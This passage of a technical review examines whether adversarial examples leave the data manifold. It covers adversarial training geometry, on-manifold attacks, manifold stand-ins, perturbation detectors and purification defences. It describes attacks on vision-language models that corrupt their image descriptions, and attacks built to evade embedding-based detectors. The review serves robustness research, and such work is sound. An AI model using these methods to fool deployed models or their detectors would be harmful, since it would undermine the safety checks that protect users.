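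At low codimension, the perturbations clearly point off the manifold. At codimension 500, they do so slightly less often than random noise, which almost always does because nearly every direction in such a space is almost perpendicular to a circle. High codimension makes the attack easier, but the angles at that codimension don't show whether the perturbations are especially likely to point off the manifold.

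*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) measured the same kind of alignment for networks with standard training, using an image generator to define a curved manifold. The part of the loss gradient along this manifold was consistently small. The same would be true of a random vector, for the reason just given, so low alignment alone does not show that training made the networks unusually sensitive to directions off the manifold.

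### Covering the neighbourhood of the manifold

Adversarial training could in principle remove unwanted sensitivity by teaching the network to classify points off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this takes many more examples than learning the manifold. To resist every change of length up to ε, a classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube that has all n dimensions of the input space, even if the manifold has only two.

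In one model of adversarial training, the network is guaranteed to answer correctly only inside balls around the training examples. If the data manifold is a flat square with sides of length 20, a grid of 225 balls of radius 1 covers it. When the codimension is 500, covering every point within distance 1 of the square takes at least 32,000 such balls.

In high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge. At codimension 500, half the volume lies more than 0.9986 from the square. At that distance, a ball of radius 1 centred on a training example extends only about 0.05 parallel to the square, so it covers very little of the outer tube. For any fixed number of examples, the share of the tube inside the balls falls to zero as the codimension grows.

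To test this, the researchers trained networks adversarially on points from two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart, with ε = 1. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and they became easier as the codimension grew. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, especially at low codimension.

The theorem allows the classifier to do anything outside the balls, which is too pessimistic for a network that generalises. Almost all CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the balls around the training images, yet adversarial training protects about half of them. The theorem explains why classifying perturbed training images correctly doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere, but it doesn't predict how robust a particular network will be.

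A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training example, needs fewer examples than the ball method for the same guarantee. Moving a point off a flat manifold at right angles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every example on the manifold, so its closest example doesn't change. Let r be the smallest distance from the manifold to the ideal boundary midway between the classes. Nearest-neighbour classification is correct throughout the tube if every point on the manifold has a training example within 2(r − ε), while the ball method needs one within r − ε.

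Halving the spacing multiplies the number of examples by about 2^d. For two parallel flat manifolds, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a ratio of at least 2^(d/2), which is about 8,000 for d = 26. But the number of examples needed for nearest-neighbour classification also grows exponentially with d, so most collections of photographs are too small for the guarantee to apply.

On MNIST, an attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on the same perturbed digits. The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier because the attack targeted the network. Changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can also turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that limit. An attack the researchers designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded, though its perturbed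 digits began to look like the class they were mistaken for.

### No single boundary is best in every norm

Even a perfectly trained boundary can't be as far as possible from the data in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres in n dimensions, each forming one class. In the L2 norm, the best boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. In the L-infinity norm, the set of points within a given distance is a cube, whose corners are √n times as far from its centre as its faces. The corners of a small cube centred just above the top of the inner sphere can touch the outer sphere, so the best L-infinity boundary passes very close to the inner sphere there.

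For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the best L2 boundary is 1 away from both spheres, while the best L-infinity boundary comes within 0.12 of the inner one. A network trained for L-infinity robustness can therefore be weak against L2 attacks even if training works as intended. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why a well-known L-infinity-trained MNIST network kept only 35% accuracy under L2 attacks, a weakness other researchers had blamed on overfitting. The proof doesn't rule out improvement in both norms, and L-infinity training also improved L2 robustness in the MNIST networks of Mickisch and colleagues.

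A robust boundary can also require a larger network. A piecewise linear boundary needs only three straight segments to separate two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, but it needs eight to stay at least 0.9 away from both. For high-dimensional spheres, the number of linear regions required grows exponentially with the dimension as the boundary approaches the ideal one.

### Damped directions inside vision-language models

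The theorems about leftover weights concern the pixels, but the inputs to later layers may also leave some directions little used. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) examined such directions in three models that describe images in words: Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. The singular value decomposition of W gives a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor, called a singular value, by which the layer stretches or shrinks each one. The parts of an input that lie along directions with singular values near zero almost disappear in the output.

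The researchers attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with an existing method that changes a model's internal representations as much as possible. In two kinds of layer within the models' feed-forward blocks, the perturbed representations shifted towards the ten most strongly damped directions, although the attack was not designed to cause this. The representations did not shift this way in attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input.

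They then designed an attack that encourages the shift. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.005, it reduced the word overlap between a model's original and new descriptions more than the strongest of six earlier attacks did. The additional reduction was 30% to 98% on Qwen2.5-VL, up to 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and up to 3% on Gemma 3. Targeting the most strongly amplified directions instead had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL.

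This mechanism differs from the one that Melamed and colleagues describe, in which leftover weights make a network respond to a direction that the data don't use. Here, the layer hardly responds to the damped directions, and the attack seems to work by moving information into them, where the layer loses it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary images vary along these directions, so the data may or may not use them.

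The explanation for the differences between models is also weak. The researchers attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of nearly erased directions. But they counted layers whose smallest singular value was below a threshold, and LLaVA-1.5 had the highest share of these, 28% compared with 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12% for Gemma 3 at a threshold of 0.001. These small values also may not come from training. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix of random weights, scaled to preserve the typical length of its input, usually has a smallest singular value of around 0.00025 before any training.

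## Are on-manifold adversarial examples just ordinary errors?

An attacker can also search only along the data manifold, so that every candidate is a realistic image. If the network misclassifies one of these images, the error cannot come from odd behaviour in parts of the input space that real images never reach. The error may then be no different from an ordinary test error.

Stutz (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, takes that view. The relevant chapter covers a study that he published with Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele in 2019, and it makes four claims:

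1. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold.
2. Adversarial examples on the manifold also exist, though they are harder to find.
3. Robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalization, the ability to classify new images correctly.
4. Robustness to ordinary attacks does not depend on generalization, so a network can in principle be both robust and accurate.

### Searching along a known manifold

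Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Stutz built FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, drawn at 28 × 28 pixels and randomly shifted, sheared, resized and rotated by up to 90° either way. Six numbers determine the transformation, so for a given letter and typeface, the manifold has an intrinsic dimension of 6 and a codimension of 778. The drawing procedure is differentiable, so an attack can compute how the loss changes with each of the six numbers.

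For real images, Stutz trained a VAE-GAN, the type of generator with an encoder and a decoder that Kim and colleagues used to study tilt. He trained a separate one for each class, so that a generator that had only seen 4s would produce only 4s. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, the CelebA portraits and the digits of EMNIST, an enlarged relative of MNIST. Here, the encoder's list for an image, called its latent code z, has ten numbers. The on-manifold attack looks for the change ζ to the code that maximises

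ℓ(decoder(z + ζ)), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

On FONTS, the six transformation numbers replace the learned code. The ordinary attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

The on-manifold attack made changes that a person could describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, while ordinary perturbations of the same images looked like noise. But the success rates of the two attacks are not directly comparable, because a small change to the code can change the pixels a lot. In one of Stutz's examples, no entry of the code moved by more than 0.16, yet at least one pixel changed by 0.99, nearly the full range from black to white.

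### Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold?

For each ordinary adversarial example on FONTS, Stutz searched for the closest image of the same letter and typeface that the drawing procedure could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation must have been nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Any sizeable component along the manifold would have made a different image the closest. Results were similar on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz approximated the manifold with a flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

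This shows that the perturbed images leave the manifold, but not that the attack is biased towards directions that lead off it. Random noise would also have passed both tests, because less than 1% of its squared length lies along the six-dimensional surface and about 6% along the 50-neighbour one. Noise behaved similarly with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles at high codimension.

Stutz also argues on theoretical grounds that if the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, the loss gradient there must point straight off the manifold. Training is supposed to make the loss roughly constant along the manifold by bringing it close to zero on all real images.

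However, a loss close to zero is not enough. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the correct class's lead, multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class. In a confident network that probability is tiny, so it shrinks the slope in every direction by the same factor and doesn't change the angle between the gradient and the manifold. The lead could vary considerably along the manifold while the loss stayed near zero. The argument works only if the loss is flatter along the manifold than off it, and that assumption is close to its conclusion.

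### More training data reduces both kinds of error

To vary generalization, Stutz trained small convolutional networks on sets of between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each set size. As the training set grew, both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell. He reports the results as charts, so the table gives the approximate ranges of their axes, which show the scale of the results but are not measured values.

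| Dataset and manifold | Test error | On-manifold attack success |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS, true manifold | 0–60% | 0–100% |
| FONTS, learned manifold | 0–60% | 0–60% |
| EMNIST, learned manifold | 0–8% | 0–8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned manifold | 10–30% | 0–20% |

The relation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz explains that the VAE-GANs for clothing did not produce images close enough to those the networks misclassify. An attack that searches only images a generator can produce will miss any errors outside that range.

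The ordinary attack's success rate, by contrast, stayed roughly the same however much training data the network had, and only adversarial training on ordinary perturbations lowered it. For one type of network, the rate was close to 100% throughout, which would hide any improvement. But Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, repeated the test with L2 attacks, which succeeded less often, and again found that the success rate did not depend on test error.

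This supports only half of the claim that robustness and accuracy are compatible, because it shows that gaining accuracy from more data doesn't reduce robustness. People usually worry that making a network robust reduces its accuracy, as adversarial training did in the curvature experiments. Stutz argues that this conflict is not inherent, because robust training needs more data.

A correlation across training-set sizes is also modest evidence that on-manifold robustness and generalization are the same thing, because more data could improve both separately. On-manifold adversarial training is a better test. It runs the on-manifold attack during training and updates the weights on the resulting images:

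minimise over the weights the average of max ℓ(decoder(z + ζ))

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, training on them should reduce test error, and Stutz reports that it does. The gain depends on how realistic the generated images are. The trained networks were still vulnerable to attacks that aren't restricted to the manifold.

A method called DMAT combines on-manifold and ordinary adversarial training. According to a review published by NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, the on-manifold part improved robustness to attacks not used in training, but most of this robustness came from the ordinary part. The advantage was much less clear on natural photographs than on images that lay exactly on the generator's manifold.

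The supplement contains one result that fits the third claim less well. An L2 attack that limited latent changes to a length of 0.3 succeeded on at most about 3% of EMNIST digits, judging by the chart. A second attack, which penalised long changes without forbidding them, succeeded on roughly 50 to 60%, though test errors were no more than a few per cent. Stutz and colleagues say only that the exact form of the relation depends on the attack. The second attack's success means that a network can have a low test error even when an attack can turn most images into on-manifold errors.

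### Errors too rare for a test set to find

Stutz argues that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalization errors because they have a non-zero probability under the data distribution. But that probability can be extremely small. Test error is the share of images that the network misclassifies, whereas the on-manifold attack estimates the share that have a misclassified image nearby. In many dimensions, a set of errors can be close to almost every image and still be so small that random testing never finds it.

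In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study a case where the data manifold is known exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It made no errors, so the error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence.

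They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct answer never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how an error can be both this rare and this close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where

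α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The z values are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and training determines the coefficients α. The network makes no errors only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

Suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all of them are wrong. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, and at a random point this total is split almost equally between the two groups. The weighted sum is then about 0.8, which is below 1, so the network answers correctly. It fails only if the second group's share of the total exceeds three quarters, which happens for about one point in 10¹⁷. Yet moving a typical point by only 0.26 can raise that share from one half to three quarters.

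Networks trained on a million points were much like this. Gilmer and colleagues report that 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, although one of their captions gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. With unlimited data, training found a perfect solution. But when they started a network at a perfect solution whose loss could still be lowered, errors appeared within 1,000 training steps while the average loss on test points fell. The loss is an average, so an error that occurs once in 10¹⁷ points barely changes it, and training does almost nothing to prevent such errors.

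They also prove a limit that holds for any classifier of these spheres. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the limit. Sixty networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, all came close to it.

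This supports Stutz in principle, since an on-manifold error here is a misclassified member of the data distribution, and the only way to increase the distance to such errors is to make fewer of them. But these errors are hard to call "ordinary" in practice, because the network had a perfect test score and the attack still found errors near typical points that no random test set of practical size would have revealed.

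It is uncertain how far this carries over to images. Each sphere has 499 intrinsic dimensions, far more than the neighbour-based estimates for CIFAR-10, and the attack on fully trained networks found no errors when there were fewer than 100 dimensions. The spheres are also symmetric in every direction, unlike images.

Gilmer and colleagues checked the last point on MNIST, this time allowing changes in any direction. They marked off a region containing 1% of the digits at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance to this region was 6.59. For a convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A region at the end of a low-variance direction held 0.01% of the digits but was only 0.084 away on average. So on real images the error rate barely constrains the distance to an error, which depends much more on the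 directions in which the errors lie. This agrees with Stutz's fourth claim and with the tilting account.

### A task with known labels

A perturbed image counts as an error only if its true class is unchanged, and neither study could check this for each image. Stutz relied on the generator to preserve the class. This assumption can fail even on FONTS, where an H turned on its side looks much like an I with broad serifs.

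Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task in which a program can compute the correct label for every image. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 latent numbers determine the curve. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images without repeating any. They then attacked it by changing either the latent numbers or the pixels, and recomputed the correct label after each latent attack.

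| Test | Standard training | Training with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 98.75% | – |
| Strongest latent attack | 94.8% | – |
| Pixel attack, L2 length 0.15 | 12.86% | 92.84% |

The error rate was 87% under the pixel attack and 5% under the latent attack, a reduction of more than 90%. The limits on the two attacks are in different units, so the exact reduction means little. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine latent limits, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and none raised the error rate above 5.2%.

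They also measured how difficult the misclassified curves were, using the latent distance from each curve to the point where its true label changes. They estimated this distance by following the gradients of a different network, trained on another family of curves, so that the estimate would be less likely to share the first network's mistakes. Only 6% of all test curves were within 0.01875 of a change of label, compared with 53% of the curves the network misclassified without any attack. In many of these, it is hard to see whether the lines touch.

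The misclassified curves from the latent attack were also closer to the true boundary than typical curves, though not as close as the ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats found that these curves looked ambiguous too, and they call such mistakes excusable. Pixel attacks worked on both easy and difficult curves, often where the crossing was obvious.

These results suggest that most easily found on-manifold errors resemble ordinary mistakes, at least with this much data. They are weaker evidence that few on-manifold errors exist, because the latent search misses some. Accuracy rose again at larger limits, which could not happen with a perfect search because a larger limit also permits every smaller change. The attack is designed to raise the loss for the original label, and in latent space it can do this by making the curve actually cross itself, in which case the network's new answer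 is correct.

Kindermans and Staats drew the latent numbers from bell-shaped and uniform distributions of known width, so an inequality like the one behind the spheres can show roughly how many errors the search misses. Because the network misclassifies 1.25% of curves, more than a third of all curves must have a misclassified curve within a latent distance of 4.8. The attack at that limit found errors for about 5% at most. Many of the missed errors may look quite different from the starting curve, so not all of them would count as adversarial examples, but the 94.8% clearly does not measure the worst case.

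The last column of the table comes from networks trained on images with random pixel noise. Kindermans and Staats regard this as inflating the manifold until it includes the perturbed images. Noise raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves. They take this as further evidence that the original errors came from leaving the manifold. The result is consistent with that explanation, but training with noise also discourages large gradients around each image, and in the experiments on flattening networks, smaller gradients improved robustness by themselves.

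At 120 × 120 pixels, the same task became easier on the manifold and harder off it. Accuracy was 99.59% on unperturbed pictures and 98.62% under the strongest latent attack, but the network with standard training became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. With noise training, accuracy under a pixel attack of the same strength per pixel fell slightly, from 92.84% to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to keep working as images grow, because the network has to learn a volume around the manifold that grows very quickly. They also note that noise training had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

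## How can one tell whether a perturbed image has left the manifold?

In the previous experiments, researchers chose the manifolds for the letters, spheres and curves, so they can calculate whether a perturbed example is still on its manifold. The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so every claim that an adversarial photograph has left it relies on an approximate surface or probability density fit to a sample of real images. This approximation can settle the question only if its error is smaller than the length of the perturbation, which is often 0.25 or less for a standard CIFAR-10 network.

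### Stand-ins for the manifold

The simplest stand-in for the manifold is the flat space spanned by the first few hundred principal components. Real images don't fill this space, so it also contains unrealistic ones. For example, blending two photographs gives a double exposure, which lies in the space whenever both photographs do. The space also omits some of what distinguishes real images, since the discarded components carry faint but real differences between classes.

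For handwritten digits, Stutz approximated the manifold near an image with a flat surface through the image's nearest neighbours. This can work, but only if the neighbours are close. A surface with a radius of curvature of 10 bends away from its tangent by about 1.25 over a distance of 5. If the neighbours are that far away, the error is five times the length of a 0.25 perturbation.

An autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained to rebuild images. Kim and colleagues used the distance between an image and its rebuilt version to study tilt, and Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to test the dimpled manifold model. The main source of error is that the rebuilt image loses detail. If a clean photograph is 3 away from its rebuilt version, a perturbation of 0.25 at right angles to that difference raises the distance only to 3.01. A very flexible autoencoder can instead copy the perturbation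 into the rebuilt image, which makes the perturbed image seem to be on the manifold.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) can produce new images, so an attacker can search among their outputs. VAEs tend to produce blurred images, and GANs often fail to produce some kinds of real image. Both can produce images that belong to no class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining a network's predictions, describes the drawback of this approach as "an additional model whose own validity must be verified".

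Diffusion models describe images with random noise added, which gives every possible image some density. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) therefore defines the manifold at each noise level as the set of images whose density exceeds a chosen threshold. How much a perturbation lowers the density depends on the noise level. If noise of width σ is added to points on a flat surface, moving a distance h off the surface multiplies the density by e^(−h²/2σ²). A perturbation that moves an image 0.25 off the surface lowers the density by a factor of about 270,000 if σ is 0.05, but by only 12% if σ is 0.5.

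Researchers can check a generative model that stands in for the data manifold by training it on artificial images whose manifold is known. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) does this with pictures of round, blurred spots, so a generated spot that isn't round must be off the manifold. Samples strayed further from the manifold when the model smoothed equally in every direction than when the smoothing followed the manifold. This check shows how a method can fail, but it can't show how large the error is for photographs.

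### Attacks that search along a stand-in

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of networks' vulnerability comes from on-manifold examples. They approximated such examples in two ways. One, a generative attack, changes an image's latent code, as Stutz's did. They used a VAE as the generator for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a GAN for ImageNet. They conditioned the VAE on class to keep the true label unchanged.

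The table shows the accuracy that each network kept under ordinary PGD and under the generative attack.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 27.3% | 4.2% |
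| ImageNet, standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones, with or without adversarial training. Their results fully support this only for adversarially trained networks, on which the generative attack was far stronger for all four datasets. With standard training, it was weaker on MNIST and slightly weaker on ImageNet.

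The sizes of the two attacks aren't comparable. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, while the generative attack could change the code by 0.1, with no limit on how much the pixels changed. Adversarial training protects only against small pixel changes, so it is unsurprising that it failed against much larger ones. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images can be far from the originals.

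It's also doubtful that the CIFAR-10 examples were on the manifold. According to an appendix, the VAE wasn't good enough for this dataset, and small changes to the latent code blurred the image. The blur alone may have caused some of the errors. Testing the networks on images encoded and decoded without any attack would show how many, but the published tables don't include this test.

An indirect check is to train on the generated examples and see whether accuracy on ordinary images improves. Stutz found that training on realistic on-manifold examples reduces test error. In the Xiao study, training on the generated examples raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 78.1%, but lowered it from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet examples, which came from the better generator, may therefore have been fairly realistic, while the CIFAR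 examples probably weren't.

### Attacks along principal components

The second attack in the Xiao study avoids the problem of unequal size. It restricts the perturbation to the first or last principal components of the image's class and limits its L2 length. On CIFAR-10, a standard WideResNet's accuracy fell from 92.14% on clean images to 12% when the attack could use the first 500 components, 22% with the last 500, and 5.27% with all 3,072.

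High-variance directions were therefore somewhat more useful to the attacker than low-variance ones, but 500 random directions might have worked about as well. If the attack had the same limit as the study's adversarial training, 0.5, then by the √(n/m) rule an attack in a random 500-dimensional subspace would be about as effective as an unrestricted attack of length 0.2. Unrestricted attacks of length 0.1 and 0.25 fooled the standard network that Paiton and colleagues measured on 46% and 98% of images. The success rates of the two restricted attacks in the Xiao study fall between these figures, at 87% and 76% of the images that the study's network had classified correctly.

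A perturbation within the first 500 components isn't necessarily on the manifold either. Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 are far below 500, so many of those directions probably lead off the curved manifold. The experiment compares high-variance with low-variance directions, which isn't quite the same as comparing on-manifold with off-manifold ones.

The results for the adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.74% when the attack is restricted to the last 1,000 components and 66.43% when it is restricted to the first. This contradicts their conclusion that the first are more dangerous, so the two labels are probably swapped. They also report 73.22% under an unrestricted attack, which should be the lowest of the three figures because an unrestricted attacker can use any perturbation available to a restricted one.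 Either the perturbation limits differed or the unrestricted attack failed to find many perturbations that cause errors.

The researchers also analysed a simple model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud. There, adversarial training multiplies the variance λ that the classifier expects along each direction by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where L is larger for weaker attacks. With L = 10, the factor is 1.19 for a direction with variance 1 and 13.7 for one with variance 0.01. Adversarial training thus prepares the classifier mostly for changes along low-variance directions, which could explain why it gives little protection on the manifold. However, the loss in this model measures how improbable an image is, not whether the classifier gets it wrong. An attack that maximises it will favour low-variance directions by construction.

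Xiao and colleagues conclude that the off-manifold assumption may not fully explain adversarial examples. Their conclusion is reasonable if the assumption is that networks fail only off the manifold, since Stutz had already found failures on a known manifold. But the existence of on-manifold examples doesn't show that ordinary attacks stay on the manifold, and Xiao and colleagues' own theory implies that ordinary attacks mainly use directions that lead off it.

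### Detecting perturbed images

If adversarial examples leave the manifold, a detector might recognise them by their position relative to clean data. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to do this. According to Xiao and colleagues, they described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability regions, close to the data manifold but not on it.

LID uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest clean examples:

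LID = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ/r_max))

where r_max is the largest of the distances. Suppose the clean examples are spread evenly over a flat disc of radius 1. At the centre of the disc, the formula gives 2, the correct dimension. For a point 1 above the centre, all the distances lie between 1 and 1.41, and the formula gives about 6.5. The estimate rises because the neighbours now seem almost equally far away, as they would in a space of more dimensions.

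*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied LID and three other measures to models that process images and text together, including two versions of CLIP. One of the other measures is the average distance to the ten nearest clean examples. The paper computed all four from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an image internally, rather than from pixels.

In one version of CLIP, perturbed embeddings had more of their squared length in directions where clean embeddings have little. They were also further from the space spanned by the first ten principal components of the clean embeddings. But the distributions of clean and perturbed embeddings differed most along the leading components, so the attack also moved embeddings a long way in directions where clean embeddings vary a lot.

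The theory behind GeoDetect doesn't show whether perturbed embeddings leave the manifold. Its main theorem, that perturbed embeddings are further from random clean ones on average, assumes that they are off the manifold. The researchers support this assumption with a formula for the most damaging embedding, which multiplies each component by λ/(σ + λ), where σ is the variance of clean embeddings in that direction and λ is positive. They interpret the formula as shrinking the components along the manifold and amplifying those that lead off it, but the factor is always below 1, so every component shrinks. Directions in which clean embeddings vary little gain a larger share of the energy only because the others shrink more.

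Detection worked well against attacks that ignored the detector. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the detector rates a perturbed example as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC above 99% for the same version of CLIP. The method did much worse when the attack targeted a model's combined representation of image and text. In a model called TCL, the AUC fell to about 33%, so perturbed image embeddings were usually closer to clean data than clean embeddings were.

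Attacks also designed to lower the detector's score reduced the AUC for nearest-neighbour distance to between 50% and 74%. LID did better, staying above 70% in 18 of 20 cases, but it fell to 32% in one test on CLIP. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues still describe the method as robust. If the evasive attacks still fooled the models, an adversarial example doesn't have to look unusual by these measures. The outlying positions that detectors find may often be a by-product of attacks that weren't designed to avoid them.

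### The manifold of images and the manifold of embeddings

The embeddings of clean images may lie near a manifold of their own, and a perturbed image can leave the image manifold while its embedding stays on the embedding manifold. Suppose the embedding is the score difference F = x₁ + 10x₂ from the earlier cat-and-dog example, which is −1 for every cat and 1 for every dog. Moving a cat straight up by 0.2 takes it off the line of real images but changes its embedding to exactly 1, so a detector that uses only the embedding could not distinguish it from a real dog.

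Conversely, a realistic image of an unfamiliar kind can have an embedding far from those of the clean examples, and a detector would flag it even though it is on the manifold. GeoDetect's results are therefore evidence about how attacks change a model's internal representations, but they provide little evidence about whether the perturbed photographs leave the image manifold.

Movement in embedding space isn't a direct measure of robustness either. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small MNIST networks adversarially, using three single-step attacks. The networks that lost the least accuracy under their own training attack had the embeddings that moved furthest on average across all three attacks. The two measures disagree partly because that training attack was much weaker than FGSM at the same nominal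 limit. An undefended network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under it and 23.2 under FGSM.

### Projecting images back onto the manifold

Projection defences replace each input with a nearby point on an approximation of the manifold and classify that point instead. In the cat-and-dog example, an exact projection sets x₂ to zero. This removes any upward perturbation and increases the distance to the boundary from about 0.1 to 1. If ordinary adversarial examples fool networks only by leaving the manifold, a good projection should make them harmless.

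An early defence, MagNet, passed images through an autoencoder. Defense-GAN searched for the GAN output closest to the input. More recent methods add enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then remove the noise with a diffusion model. Many of these defences worked against attacks designed for the unprotected classifier, but later evaluations, in which the attacker took the defence into account, generally found much less protection.

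Liu and Wei (2025) recount in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that the original evaluation of diffusion purification reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two later evaluations lowered this to about 46%, and a third, which removed the effect of randomness, found 16.8%. Real attackers can't predict the random noise, so the last figure understates the practical protection, but it is a better guide to how much of the protection comes from geometry.

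Liu and Wei also tested whether purification restores the original image, and found that it moved attacked images further away. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification. Most of this movement came from the random noise, which affected the result about 170 times as much as the choice of starting image within the attack limit.

With its noise held fixed, purification shrank a cloud of randomly perturbed images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, and the methods that compressed images more gave more robustness. Liu and Wei attribute this to diffusion models compressing off-manifold changes while largely preserving on-manifold ones. The amount of shrinkage is consistent with their explanation, since projecting random noise onto a flat surface of about 180 dimensions would shrink it by the same factor. But milder compression in every direction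 could also produce that figure.

*Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related kind of generator trained on MNIST. Shifting the generator's starting noise by a length of 2 in random directions still produced valid digits, which differed from one another mainly along the edges of the strokes. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a finished digit is perturbed adversarially.

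A successful projection is weak evidence for the off-manifold claim, because the defence may work for other reasons. Diffusion purification adds randomness that obscures the gradient, and autoencoders remove fine detail. Liu and Wei found that purification made attacked images, as a group, more like clean ones on a standard measure of image quality, but the methods that did this best weren't consistently the most robust.

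A failed projection doesn't refute the claim either. The attacker is now targeting the projection and the classifier together, and the perturbation that fools this combination may differ from one that fools the classifier alone. If the projection returns a realistic image of the original class and the classifier still gets it wrong, the attacker has found an on-manifold error, even if the attacked input was off the manifold. If the projection returns an unrealistic image or one of another class, the fault lies in the stand-in. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show which case is more common, so someone has to inspect the projected images.

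### Do off-manifold changes carry over between networks?

In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (September 2026) use the off-manifold claim to explain why many adversarial examples fool only the network they were designed for. They argue that different networks have similar boundaries near real images but different ones further off the manifold, so a perturbation that drifts off the manifold exploits quirks of one network and fails on others. In their ImageNet experiments, suppressing the supposed off-manifold components made perturbations more likely to fool other networks.

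Whether the suppressed components were off-manifold is uncertain. The main evidence is success rates and changes in the networks' internal features, and the default substitute for projection onto the manifold is resizing the image. Resizing removes fine detail, so the result could mean only that networks agree more about coarse patterns than fine ones. Generative models worked somewhat better than resizing, which fits the geometric explanation, but they also tend to remove fine detail.

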